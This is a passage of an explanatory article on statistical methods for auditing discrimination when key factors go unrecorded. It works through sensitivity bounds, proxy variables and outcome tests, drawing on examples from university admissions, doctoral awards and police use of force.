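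At the simulated university, 80% of men and 20% of women apply to one department, and 20% of men and 80% of women apply to the other. The two shares add up to exactly 100% in each department, so the test could not detect the referral effect there either. The average sum falls as the number of departments rises, because each sex's shares total 100% across all departments. With 101 departments, the average is about 2%.

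Combining departments would make the sums larger but defeat the purpose of the test. If an auditor treated Berkeley's six departments as one, the share of men admitted and the share of women rejected would add up to 44.5% + 69.6% = 114%, which violates the inequality. But this violation would show only that men had a higher overall admission rate than women. Merging the departments makes the influence of gender through department choice part of the direct arrow, and nobody disputes that this influence existed.

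### Cum laude doctorates in the Netherlands

Bhadane and colleagues also applied their test to data on 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. The data came from Thijs Bol's 2023 study of *cum laude*, a distinction for outstanding doctorates. The university awarded it to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike the gap at Berkeley, this gap remained when Bol compared men and women in the same field.

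If nothing hidden influences both the choice of field and the award, we can conclude from the conditional independence test that the awards were unfair. But a student's talent for a subject, for example, could influence both. When Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a factor, they again found no violation in a million posterior samples and concluded that fairness was undecidable.

The rarity of the award also makes a violation nearly impossible here. Only 6.57% of men received it, so the share of all men who were in a given field and received the award, plus the share of all women who were in that field and did not, could exceed 100% only if over 93% of all women were in that field. A violation in the other direction would require over 96% of all men to be in just one of the six fields.

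The change of verdict therefore does not mean that Bhadane and colleagues found evidence of a hidden factor. The gap within fields remains, and a critic who attributes it to talent would have to argue that women's talent matched their fields less well or was otherwise less likely to earn the distinction. Bol's data also include the gender composition of the supervisory teams and dissertation committees. Bhadane and colleagues left this out of their analysis and accordingly limit their conclusion to what an auditor can learn from gender, field and award alone.

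## Applicants who never reach the records

The audits so far begin with people who applied, but informal selection can happen earlier. A professor may encourage only some students to apply, or a department may read only the files that a colleague has mentioned. The records then include only the candidates who passed this selection, and comparing the men and women among them can give the wrong impression of both the selection and the committee.

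### A pool of 2,000 candidates

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women want to study at a university, and 400 of each are strong candidates. The informal step lets through all the strong men but only three quarters of the strong women, and a larger share of the ordinary men than of the ordinary women. The committee ignores gender and admits 60% of the strong candidates it sees and 20% of the ordinary ones.

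| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates who pass the informal step | 400 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Ordinary candidates who pass it | 300 of 600 | 100 of 600 |
| Files in the records | 700 | 400 |
| Admitted | 300 | 200 |
| Admission rate in the records | 43% | 50% |
| Admission rate among all candidates | 30% | 20% |

Women's admission rate is 7 points higher than men's in the records but 10 points lower in the whole pool. Women faced a higher standard at the informal step, so 75% of the women with files are strong, compared with 57% of the men. An auditor who saw only gender and result might suspect the committee of favouring women.

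Suppose the committee also discriminates and admits only 50% of strong women and 15% of ordinary women. It then admits 165 of the 400 women who apply, or 41%, against 43% of the men. Chance could easily produce a difference that small among 1,100 applicants, so the auditor would probably find nothing wrong. But women are at a disadvantage in both steps, and only 16.5% of all female candidates get in.

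If the records include each candidate's strength, the auditor can compare strong women with strong men and see how the committee treats them. But the auditor still can't tell whether the informal step discriminates, because a fair step could produce the same 1,100 files. Suppose only 500 women had wanted to apply, 300 of them strong, and the informal step had let through every strong candidate and half of the ordinary ones, regardless of gender. The records would be identical, but with the neutral committee, 40% of female candidates and 30% of male candidates would get in.

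Candidates may also screen themselves. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023) models two rivals deciding whether to apply when a gatekeeper will screen them first. In the model, a candidate becomes more selective about applying if the gatekeeper can judge the rival more accurately. If professors know their male students better, women might apply only when they are more confident of their chances, which would again make the women in the records stronger.

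A change in who applies can also make admission rates more equal without any change in how the committee treats similar applicants. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Recruit to reject?*, found that African American applications to Harvard rose sharply from the Class of 2009 onwards, mainly because more students with low SAT scores applied. African Americans' share of admitted students hardly changed. According to a JBHE news item about the research, *Study Charges Harvard With Recruiting Black Applicants Who Have No Chance* (2019), African Americans' admission rate was twice that of Asian Americans in 2000, but the two rates were about the same by 2017. Among applicants with high SAT scores, the large racial differences in admission rates remained.

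### The missing police encounters

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020), the study that made this problem prominent, examined how missing records affect estimates of racial bias in police use of force. Officers in New York file a report when they stop someone, but not when they let someone walk by. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing. The white people in the records are then more dangerous on average, and officers use force against a larger share of them. A comparison of recorded stops would suggest a bias against white people.

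The size of the error depends on how many stops of minority civilians would not have happened to a white person in the same situation. Call their share of all recorded minority stops θ. An ordinary comparison uses the rate of force against stopped white people to estimate what stopped minority civilians would have experienced had they been white. For the share θ, the correct figure is zero, because without a stop there would have been no force. This gives a simple correction:

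effect of race on stopped minority civilians = recorded gap + θ × rate of force against stopped white people

The recorded gap is therefore too low whenever θ is above zero and officers use any force against stopped white people. Controlling for more features of the encounter does not help, even if the controls make minority and white encounters perfectly comparable before the stop.

In the admissions example, men correspond to minority civilians, because each is the group that enters the records more easily, and admission corresponds to force. With the neutral committee, 700 men have files, but only 400 of them would have had one as women, so θ is 300/700, or 43%. The corrected effect is −7.1 + 0.43 × 50 = 14.3 points. This equals 100 of the 700 recorded men, which matches the difference between the 300 the committee admitted and the 200 it would have admitted had all 700 been women.

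Knox and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Officers never use force without a stop, and they record every stop that involves force.
- Officers never stop a white person whom they would have ignored as a member of a minority.
- Force is at least as likely in situations where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only minority civilians.
- Once the analyst controls for the recorded circumstances, officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable situations.

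They do not defend the last assumption as realistic. Their point is that the missing encounters cause an error even if it holds.

The correction above covers stopped minority civilians. For the average effect over all stops, the analyst also needs to know how much force police would have used against the stopped white civilians if they had been members of a minority. The records do not show which minority stops are comparable to the white stops, so Knox and colleagues derive bounds. If the auditor knows θ, their formula gives a range of 6 to 18 points for the 1,100 files in the admissions example, where the true value is 9 points. The lower end applies if the committee admits the 400 men who would have had a file as women at no higher a rate than the other 300, and the upper end applies if all 300 admitted men are among those 400.

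Police records contain almost no information about θ, so Knox and colleagues took estimates of it from earlier research. They were reanalyzing about five million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already studied. One earlier study had compared stops with previous arrests in each racial group, which implied a θ of 32% for Black civilians. Another had compared how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, which implied at least 34%. With the more cautious estimate, the results changed as follows.

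| Force against Black and Hispanic civilians that would not have happened had they been white | Ordinary comparison | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all uses of force | 10% | 39% |
| Times officers laid hands on someone | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| People handcuffed | 10,000 | 56,000 |

About three quarters of the corrected figure for laying hands on someone comes from the correction, which depends on a value of θ that cannot be estimated from the stop records. The two earlier studies used different methods and found nearly the same value, which makes it more credible, but an admissions auditor would rarely have even one such study.

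### Studying the committee's decision alone

Gaebler and colleagues ask only how the second decision-maker responds to perceived race or gender, whatever happened in the first step. For the committee that ignores gender, that response is zero. The 14.3 points from the correction measure the combined effect of the informal step and the committee, so the two results do not conflict.

The records are enough to answer the narrower question if two conditions hold. *Subset ignorability* means that among people in the records who are alike on the recorded features, gender is unrelated to how the committee would treat them as men or as women. *Overlap* means every kind of applicant in the records includes both men and women. Subset ignorability holds if the records contain everything the committee used. In the example with the discriminatory committee, an auditor who knows each candidate's strength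 finds a gap of 10 points among strong candidates and 5 among ordinary ones. The average gap, weighted by the 700 strong and 400 ordinary files, is 8.2 points. Without knowing strength, the auditor finds a gap of 1.6 points.

Gaebler and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data about arrests and charges, with 25 combinations of discrimination by police officers and prosecutors. When the analyst had the arrest reports that the prosecutors read, the estimates of the prosecutors' discrimination were correct on average, however biased the arrests were. Without the reports, the estimates were too low.

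They also studied 34,871 real felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. Adjusting for criminal history, alleged offence and other features of the case reduced the gap to 2.5 points. The data lacked some of the evidence that prosecutors saw, such as forensic results.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) called subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a reply to the first version of that paper. Suppose chance alone determined the civilian's race in every encounter, and officers stopped white civilians only for assault but minority civilians for jaywalking too. The condition would then hold only if officers were as violent towards jaywalkers as towards attackers. If encounters with minority and white civilians also differed before the stop, the resulting error would have to cancel the error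 from selection exactly.

This criticism is correct for the admissions example if the records omit strength. The condition then requires equal admission rates for the 300 men who would have had no file if they had been women and for the other 400, but the committee admits 33% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the records include strength, however, the condition holds without any coincidence, because the committee treats all strong men alike and all ordinary men alike.

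Knox and colleagues accept that the ordinary comparison works if race does not affect the first decision, or if no unrecorded factor influences both decisions. They also concede that their first article sometimes called its assumptions "necessary" too loosely. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether real records are complete enough. An officer's sense of threat can lead to both a stop and the use of force, and forms don't record it reliably. In their later version, Gaebler and colleagues agree that discrimination is hard to isolate when one person makes both decisions, as with the use of force.

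An admissions committee that reads only written files is more like the prosecutors than the police officer. An auditor can ask for the same files and compare applicants to get a reasonable estimate of the committee's own bias. The estimate becomes unreliable if the professor who encouraged a student to apply also speaks to the committee on the student's behalf, because the referral then influences both the student's decision to apply and the committee's decision, and appears in neither record. It is also unreliable in doctoral programmes where the same professor answers students' first enquiries and later selects among the applicants. In those programmes, an experiment such as emailing professors under different names is a better way to study how they respond to first enquiries.

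### Adding the missing candidates

To audit the whole process, an auditor needs information about people without files. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021) warn in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that an average effect among recorded people can have the opposite sign to the effect in the whole population.

For example, suppose 200 men and 800 women want to study nursing. The informal step lets through 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and it would have stopped every one of them had they been of the other gender. The committee then admits half of each group. Overall, 15% of men and 10% of women get in, so being a man is an advantage. But the records hold only the 60 men, whose chance of admission was 50 percentage points higher because they were men, and the 160 women, whose chance would have been 50 points lower if they had been men. Among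 these 220 applicants, the average effect of being a man is −23 points. Knox and colleagues rule out such cases with their second assumption.

Zhao and colleagues recommend estimating a ratio for the whole population instead. A candidate's chance of admission is the chance of having a file times the chance of admission with a file, which leads to this formula:

men's chance ÷ women's chance = (men's recorded rate ÷ women's recorded rate) × (men per woman in the records ÷ men per woman in the pool)

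In the first example, this is 0.857 × 1.75 = 1.5, which matches the ratio of the true rates, 30% to 20%. The auditor needs only the ratio of men to women in the pool, not its size. The auditor can also drop the second and third assumptions of Knox and colleagues, but still needs the fourth.

The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of the groups in the pool. In the New York data, the recorded risk of force was 1.29 times as high for Black as for white civilians. When Zhao and colleagues used a population survey of the metropolitan area to estimate whom officers encounter, this risk ratio rose to 13.6, and with a national survey of contact with the police it rose to 32.3. Neither survey counts the people whom officers see. The census figures they used for a separate analysis by precinct have the same problem, since they list 25 residents in the precinct that covers Central Park, where officers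 mostly meet visitors. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) used mobile-phone location data to better estimate whom officers see and obtained "drastically different estimates". The surveys are stronger evidence that the recorded risk ratio is too low than they are for any particular number.

A newer method, from *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026), adds the missing people to the data. The researchers choose a plausible number of white civilians whom officers would have stopped if they had belonged to a minority, and enter each as a case without force. For the university, the auditor would add the 300 women who would have had a file if they had been men, and count them as not admitted. The women's admission rate would then fall from 50% to 29% (200/700), and men would lead by 14.3 points.

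The second step checks how much the conclusion depends on the assumption that officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable situations. The assumption could fail if, for example, officers who use force more readily patrol where they meet more minority civilians. Leavitt and colleagues found a substantial racial disparity in force in New York after adding plausible numbers of missing cases. But fairly small departures from the assumption of comparable situations undermined the conclusion that discrimination in the use of force caused the disparity. Data on the racial composition of patrol areas ruled out few of these departures.

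### Who counts as a candidate

Some of these assumptions are more plausible for universities than for the police. Nobody can be admitted without a file, whereas officers may leave minor uses of force unreported. But the assumption that the informal step never helps women is less safe. A programme that encourages girls to study engineering leads some women to apply who would not have applied had they been men.

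To make the comparison with all candidates, an auditor must also decide whom to count. Knox and colleagues define an encounter as any sighting of a civilian by an officer, and propose using traffic cameras to count drivers whom the police do not stop. School systems usually have better data than police researchers, because they often have records of the gender and marks of every pupil who meets a university's entry requirements. But these records don't show who would have applied with some encouragement. In the first example, counting 500 interested women instead of 1,000 turns men's 10-point lead into a 10-point lead for women. An auditor can avoid guessing who was interested by counting all qualified pupils, but the result then includes differences in what men and women want to study.

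A model trained on the files has the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research on lending in which tests on approved applicants were misleading about how accurate and fair an algorithm was for all applicants. Suppose the university with the neutral committee trained a model on gender and result alone, then abolished the informal step and scored all 2,000 candidates. The model would predict admission for 43% of men and 50% of women, but the committee would admit 36% of each.

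## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and proxies for an unrecorded pathway

When the records cannot show why a gap exists, an auditor can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. The auditor has to supply information from outside the data, such as a limit on the factor's strength or a recorded variable that partly reveals it.

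### One formula with two uses

Suppose an unrecorded factor raises every applicant's chance of admission by the same amount. Among men and women who are alike on the recorded features, its contribution to men's lead is

effect of the factor on admission × (share of men who have it − share of women who have it)

For referrals, this is the term ργ. Subtracting it from the observed gap leaves α, the committee's own response to gender.

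At the two-department university, a referral raised the chance of admission by 30 percentage points and men were 20 points more likely to have one, which explained men's whole 6-point lead in each department. A factor that raised the chance by 60 points and was 10 points more common among men would also explain it. Both the factor's effect and the difference in how common it is must be at least 6 points, because neither can exceed 100. An auditor who is sure that no single unrecorded factor is more than 5 points more common among men can therefore reject any explanation that attributes the whole lead to one such factor.

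Now suppose men and women are admitted at equal rates, but women hold an unrecorded qualification 15 percentage points more often than men, and it raises the chance of admission by 40 points. It contributes 0.40 × (−15) = −6 points to the gap (men minus women), so equal treatment would put women 6 points ahead. Something else must therefore favour men by 6 points.

The first calculation tests whether a gap could arise without a preference for men, and the second tests whether such a preference could exist without a gap, using the same arithmetic. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* that unobserved differences can make an audit overstate or understate inequity. An auditor who looks for hidden factors only after finding a gap will be too lenient, because that search can only count in the university's favor.

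Neither calculation shows what is fair. Referrals may explain a gap and still be unfair, and in the second example, women should be ahead only if the committee is right to value the qualification.

The shares in the formula must also refer to the people the auditor compares. At the university where everyone with a referral applied to the first department, referrals were twice as common among men overall but equally common among that department's male and female applicants, so referrals contributed nothing to the department's gap.

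### Where the limits come from

In Berkeley's Department A, the admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women. Suppose an auditor can justify assuming that good preparation raised the chance of admission by at most 40 points and was at most 30 points more common in one sex than in the other. Preparation then contributed at most 12 points to the gap in either direction. If the department's preference was the same for all applicants, it favoured women by between 8 and 32 points, a much narrower range than the −84 to 80 points that the data allow without such limits.

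*MediPFN* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning method for measuring indirect effects, uses the same product to bound the error from a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In one simulation, the hidden factor's effect on the outcome was 1.563 and its prevalence differed by at most 0.213 between groups with the same mediator value, so the error could be at most 0.333. The researchers took both numbers from the process that generated their data, but a real auditor would have to justify them.

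In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed tools that calculate such limits from standard regression results and can handle several hidden factors at once. Researchers use expert knowledge to set the limits, often by arguing that a hidden factor is unlikely to matter more than an important recorded one.

Byun and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind to study who received Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug. They wanted to know whether patients who would have died without it were equally likely to receive it in each racial group. Doctors may have known things about their patients that the records omit, so the researchers assumed that, among patients with the same recorded features, those who would die without the drug were between 1/γ and γ times as likely to receive it as those who would survive without it.

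Black patients had a lower treatment rate than white patients for every γ up to 1.11, and a lower rate than Asian patients for every γ up to 1.21. For comparison, diabetes changed the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden factor as influential as diabetes therefore could not account for the whole difference between Black and white patients, but a slightly more influential one could. Byun and colleagues say that γ is an assumption and cannot be estimated from the data.

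A benchmark can also be too weak. At the simulated university, a referral was worth two standard deviations of test score. An auditor who assumed that no unrecorded factor could be worth more than one standard deviation would have ruled out the actual cause of the gap.

Some auditors report results for many limits on the strength of confounding instead of choosing one. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) does this in an audit by sex, where the lower bound on the estimated harm was at least 0.172 at every strength tried. The auditor still chooses the largest strength to test, and a stronger confounder might overturn the finding.

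### Bounds on direct and indirect effects

The product formula treats the gap as a single number. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, derived separate bounds for the direct effect, the indirect effect through recorded mediators, and the *spurious effect*, which comes from common causes of group membership and the outcome. The auditor supplies the records, a causal graph and a limit Γ on hidden confounding, where Γ = 1 means there is none. The calculation has three steps:

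1. Split each effect into parts that the data determine and parts that hidden confounders could distort.
2. Find the lowest and highest values of the second kind of part that a confounder within the limit could produce.
3. Combine the results into a lower and an upper bound for each effect.

According to Schröder and colleagues, no narrower bounds would be valid for the same limit. The main assumption is that the real confounding is no stronger than Γ allows.

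In the simplest version, with two genders, Γ is the largest factor by which knowing the hidden variable can change the odds that an applicant is a man. Consider again the department that admits 62% of men and 56% of women. Suppose an unrecorded qualification is linked to gender, perhaps because women had to meet a higher standard before they could apply. The limit then gives these ranges for women's admission rate if the department treated them as it treats men:

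| Γ | Women's admission rate if treated as men | Women's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 6 points |
| 1.1 | 58% to 65% | 2 to 9 points |
| 1.2 | 54% to 68% | −2 to 12 points |
| 2 | 31% to 81% | −25 to 25 points |

Equal treatment becomes possible at a Γ of about 1.16. This value allows only a weak link between the hidden factor and gender, but Γ does not limit the factor's effect on admission. At 1.16, the factor could explain the gap only if it completely determined who gets in.

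A factor held by 40% of men and 20% of women, like the referral, requires Γ = 2. The range at Γ = 2 is so wide because it allows for a factor that is just as unevenly distributed but decides every case. If the auditor could also show that the factor's effect is at most 30 points, the product formula would narrow the range for women's disadvantage to between 0 and 12 points.

Schröder and colleagues leave the choice of Γ to practitioners, who can base it on domain knowledge or on the strength of a recorded variable. If neither helps, they can raise Γ until the bounds include zero and report that value. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes these as the two main kinds of sensitivity analysis: calculating bounds for a given strength of confounding, and finding the strength that would explain an effect away. It warns that some methods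 of the second kind can imply wider bounds than the data allow with no assumption about that strength.

Schröder and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict outcomes while keeping the worst-case value of each effect close to zero. They compared it with two other networks on simulated data with hidden confounding:

| Network | Bounds on the direct effect | Bounds on the indirect effect |
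|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

These are averages over five runs. Most of the improvement in the indirect effect comes from training for fairness at all. The further gain in the direct effect is about as large as the second network's standard deviation between runs (0.05).

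In data on US prisoners sentenced for drug offences, the ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case network predicted similar lengths for both groups. The constraint therefore changes the predictions, but this result cannot show that the chosen limit was right, because nobody knows the true hidden confounding in these data.

The method also assumes that the mediators are recorded, so it would count an unrecorded referral as part of gender's direct effect.

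### Sampling models that fit the records

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, avoid a numerical limit on confounding. They study measures of *counterfactual fairness*, which concern whether a person would have received the same result with a different gender, race or age. *Partial identification* means finding the range of values that the data and assumptions allow when they do not determine a single one. The inputs are records with a limited number of categories, a fairness measure and background knowledge about causes. The method works as follows:

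1. An algorithm searches for causal graphs that fit the patterns of dependence in the records.
2. The auditor discards graphs that contradict background knowledge, for example because they make a person's criminal record a cause of their age.
3. For each remaining graph, a program draws thousands of complete models that could have produced the records, including their hidden variables, and calculates the fairness measure in each.
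4. The auditor sorts the results and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

The third step is feasible because a hidden variable needs only a limited number of values to represent every possibility. If hidden causes link four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough.

In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects. Rho and colleagues then studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The indirect effect of being male on the chance of a high score was between −2.0 and 16.6 percentage points. For defendants over 30, being under 30 would have directly raised that chance by between 3.3 and 45.1 points. For race, the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero, and the spurious effect of being African American was between 23.5 and 27.7 points.

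The result for race looks much more precise than the others mainly because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score, which makes the direct and indirect effects zero by assumption. The spurious effect must then equal the observed gap of 25.4 points. The narrow range around it reflects only the limited sample, not the possibility that the graph wrongly leaves out a path.

This could happen in an admissions audit. The search algorithm treats independence in the data as evidence that there is no arrow between two variables, so it relies on the faithfulness assumption. At the university where the committee gives women 6 extra points to offset men's referrals, the algorithm would find no gap within departments and remove the arrow from gender to admission.

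A 95% range can also exclude models that fit the records perfectly. When several models fit the records equally well, how often the program draws each one depends on the prior, the starting assumption about how likely each model is. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest values drawn to approximate the worst case. The method doesn't require a limit on confounding, but the auditor is responsible for the graph and the prior, which are harder for an outsider to question than a single number.

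### Two proxies and an exact answer

A referral may leave traces even if nobody records it. Suppose the admissions office logs phone calls from professors and former students about applicants. In the department that admits 62% of men and 56% of women, the log shows a call for 70% of applicants with a referral and 10% of those without, regardless of gender. It therefore shows calls for 34% of men and 22% of women.

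The log is a *proxy* for the referral, but comparing men and women with the same log entry would remove only part of the referral effect. Men would still lead by 5.6 points among applicants with a logged call and by 3.1 points among the rest, because men are more likely to have a referral than women with the same entry.

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, show how a second proxy can correct this error. Suppose a confidential questionnaire, which the committee never sees, asks applicants whether anyone has promised to recommend them. Half of the men say yes:

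| Men's answer | Call logged | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 52% | 71% |
| No | 16% | 53% |

Men who answered yes have logged calls 36 percentage points more often, and their admission rate is 18 points higher. Each extra point of logged calls therefore goes with a half-point increase in the admission rate. Women have logged calls 12 points less often than men, which corresponds to a 6-point lower admission rate. If men had the same referrals as women, the department would admit 62 − 6 = 56% of them, the same rate as for women, so referrals explain the entire gap and the direct effect of gender is zero.

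The auditor reaches this answer without seeing a single referral or knowing how reliable the log is. In general, the auditor looks for a *bridge function* h, which gives each value of the log a number such that

E[Y | man, questionnaire answer] = E[h(log) | man, questionnaire answer]

for both answers. Here h is 0.95 with a logged call and 0.45 without one. Averaging h over the women's log entries gives 0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.45 = 0.56, the rate for men with women's referrals.

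The answer is exact only under these conditions:

- Among applicants with the same referral status, the log is unrelated to gender and to the questionnaire answer. This fails if staff log calls about men more carefully.
- Among applicants of the same gender and referral status, the questionnaire answer is unrelated to admission. Men may exaggerate more than women, but confident applicants must not both say yes more often and do better in interviews.
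- The proxies vary enough to reflect every relevant difference in the hidden mediator. Statisticians call this *completeness*. It fails if the committee distinguishes between no referral, a weak one and a strong one, because two yes-or-no proxies cannot capture three levels.
- No hidden factor influences any two of gender, referrals and admission. Talent would violate this condition if it brought students both referrals and better chances of admission, unless the records measured it.

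A suitable bridge function must also exist. Instead of supplying a sensitivity limit, the auditor has to defend each condition with knowledge of how the admissions office works. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) extends the approach to cases with a second mediator alongside the hidden one, which might be useful when referrals also influence department choice.

An estimate can be imprecise even when the formula behind it is exact. Ghassami and colleagues tested their 2021 method on 1,000 simulated data sets of each size. When every variable was a single number and each data set had 4,000 cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 96.9% of the time and had an average width of 0.288. With a two-part mediator, two-part proxies and five background variables, the average width was 2.402. Doubling the number of cases reduced it only to 1.372.

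### A range from one proxy

An auditor with only the call log lacks the questionnaire used to find the bridge function. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* that a single proxy can still give a range for the effect, even without completeness. The log must be unrelated to gender among applicants with the same referral status, there must again be no hidden common causes, and a non-negative bridge function must exist, although the auditor does not need to find it.

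For each log entry, the auditor divides the share of women who have it by the share of men who have it. Multiplying men's admission rate by the smallest and largest of these ratios gives the bounds:

- logged call: 22% ÷ 34% = 0.65, and 0.65 × 62% = 40%
- no logged call: 78% ÷ 66% = 1.18, and 1.18 × 62% = 73%

If men had women's referrals, the department would therefore admit between 40% and 73% of them. Women's actual admission rate is 56%, so the direct effect of gender lies between 16 points in favour of women and 17 points in favour of men. This range includes the correct answer, zero, but also serious bias in either direction.

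In this example, a poor proxy can give a narrower range than a good one. If the log recorded every referral perfectly, the same formula would give a wider range, from 31% to 83%. If staff filled in the log at random, men and women would have the same distribution of entries and the formula would give exactly 62%, which wrongly implies that referrals play no role. A random log violates the assumption that a bridge function exists, but the auditor cannot test that assumption without seeing the referrals. An auditor with several valid proxies can calculate a range from each and keep the overlap.

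Ghassami and colleagues simulated the related problem of hidden confounders, using an outcome and a hidden factor with three values each. With a proxy of the same kind as the call log, the ranges were 0.56 wide on average when the proxy had three values and 1.05 wide when it had seven. They also tested a hidden factor with seven values and a proxy with only three, so the required bridge function did not exist. The ranges still contained the true value in 98.4% of cases. This fell to 62.2% with a proxy more like the questionnaire, which may depend on the treatment but not directly on the outcome.

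They also applied the second kind of proxy to data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. Using one blood measurement as a proxy for the patients' unrecorded condition, they estimated that the procedure reduced survival during the first 30 days by between 0.09 and 2.25 days. Earlier studies that assumed completeness had estimated reductions of 1.66 and 1.70 days. The new range includes both figures, but allowing for sampling error widens it to between a loss of 2.74 days and a gain of 0.40 days, so without the completeness assumption there is no longer clear evidence of harm.

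### Equal groups in the wrong order

The methods described so far estimate effects on groups. A university that wants to correct its ranking of applicants also has to decide which women to move up, and by how much.

One approach replaces each woman's score with the score at the same rank in the men's distribution, so the top-scoring woman gets the top-scoring man's score. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) applies this to the mediators as well as the outcome. If a mediator is missing from the records, a university might adjust only the final score. Boustani and Bothmann (2026), in *Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators*, show that this can remove the disparity between groups but still rank individuals unfairly.

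Suppose the committee adds 10 points for a referral. Both men have one, but only one of the two women does:

| Applicant | Score without referral | Committee's score | After matching ranks | If everyone had a referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, with a referral | 60 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Beth, without one | 65 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Carl, with a referral | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| David, with a referral | 65 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

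Matching the ranks gives women and men the same scores, so an audit of group averages would find nothing wrong. But the correction keeps Beth behind Anna, even though Beth has lost the most from the unequal referrals and would have been ahead if both had a referral.

Boustani and Bothmann propose *Causal Mediator Flows* for this problem. The method uses a neural network to infer a hidden mediator from proxies, then adjusts the mediator and the outcome along the arrows of the causal graph, rather than only the final score. In the example, it might infer from the call log that Beth probably had no referral, and raise her score more than Anna's.

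They report that modelling the hidden mediator brought rankings closer to the fair order in simulations and in a law-school ranking study, and gave useful information about uncertainty, but they describe this evidence as preliminary. With this method, a university needs proxies that are informative about individual applicants, but it does not have to supply a sensitivity limit. The call log would be a weak proxy because it misses 30% of referrals, and more than a third of the women with a logged call have no referral.

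## Evidence from outside the application file

Sensitivity limits and proxies are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. An auditor can also look outside the admissions data at how admitted students later perform, how people respond to applications that differ only in gender, and what staff wrote to one another. Some of this evidence would not reveal an unrecorded referral.

### The students who only just got in

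If a university sets a higher bar for women, the women it only just admits should do better in their degrees than the men it only just admits. Comparing these two groups is called an *outcome test*. *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?* (Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens, 2016) traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 book on discrimination.

Comparing the average marks of admitted men and women can give the wrong answer about which group faced the higher bar. Suppose a university admits men with an expected final mark of at least 60 and women with at least 65. Half of the admitted men are expected to get 60 and half 80, so they average 70. Among the admitted women, 80% are expected to get 65 and 20% to get 80, so they average 68. Someone comparing these averages might conclude that women got in more easily, even though their bar was 5 marks higher.

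Later results can still help with a question that the admissions records left open. At the university where half of the men and a quarter of the women had a referral, two accounts fitted the records equally well. Either professors overlooked half of the strong women, or fewer women were strong in the first place. The accounts make different predictions about the students who got in:

| | Professors overlooked strong women | Fewer women were strong |
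|---|---|---|
| Strong students among admitted men | 63% | 63% |
| Strong students among admitted women | 58% | 36% |

An auditor could therefore use exam results to tell which account is right. But admitted women are weaker on average than admitted men even in the first account, where strong women had a lower chance of admission than strong men. An auditor who compared only the averages would conclude that the university had favored women.

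The outcome test can also detect a bonus for referrals that have nothing to do with ability. Suppose the committee adds 10 points for a referral and admits everyone with a total of at least 60. Applicants with a referral then need only 50 points of their own. Some women have referrals too, so the weakest admitted man and the weakest admitted woman both have 50, but the averages for men and women who only just got in differ. If 40% of men and 20% of women have a referral at every score, and applicants are spread evenly over the scores, these men average 56 points and these women 58. The 2-point difference is the 10-point bonus multiplied by the 20-percentage-point difference in how common referrals are. If referred students performed 10 points better than their scores suggest, this difference would disappear and the test would show no discrimination.

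### A British university with equal success rates

Researchers can't easily tell which applicants only just got in, because admissions tutors know things about applicants that researchers don't. University exam results exist only for students who enrolled, and tutors may value qualities that exams don't measure. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore based their main test on scores and decisions from the admissions process, and used university exam results only as supporting evidence.

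The study covered two cohorts of applicants to a competitive undergraduate programme at a selective British university. It included only those who had reached the interview stage, about a third of all applicants, chosen mainly by their aptitude test scores. The data included their school exam, aptitude, essay and interview scores, but left out their reference letters to protect their anonymity.

In the researchers' model, tutors admit an applicant if the performance they expect reaches a bar, which may differ between men and women. Their expectation depends on the recorded scores and on unrecorded qualities, such as those described in the letters. The researchers looked for pairs in which a man had clearly better scores than a woman but a lower chance of admission. In the simplest case, the argument runs as follows:

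1. The man's chance is at most 50%, so the typical man with his scores does not rise above the men's bar.
2. The woman's chance is above 50%, so the typical woman with her scores reaches the women's bar.
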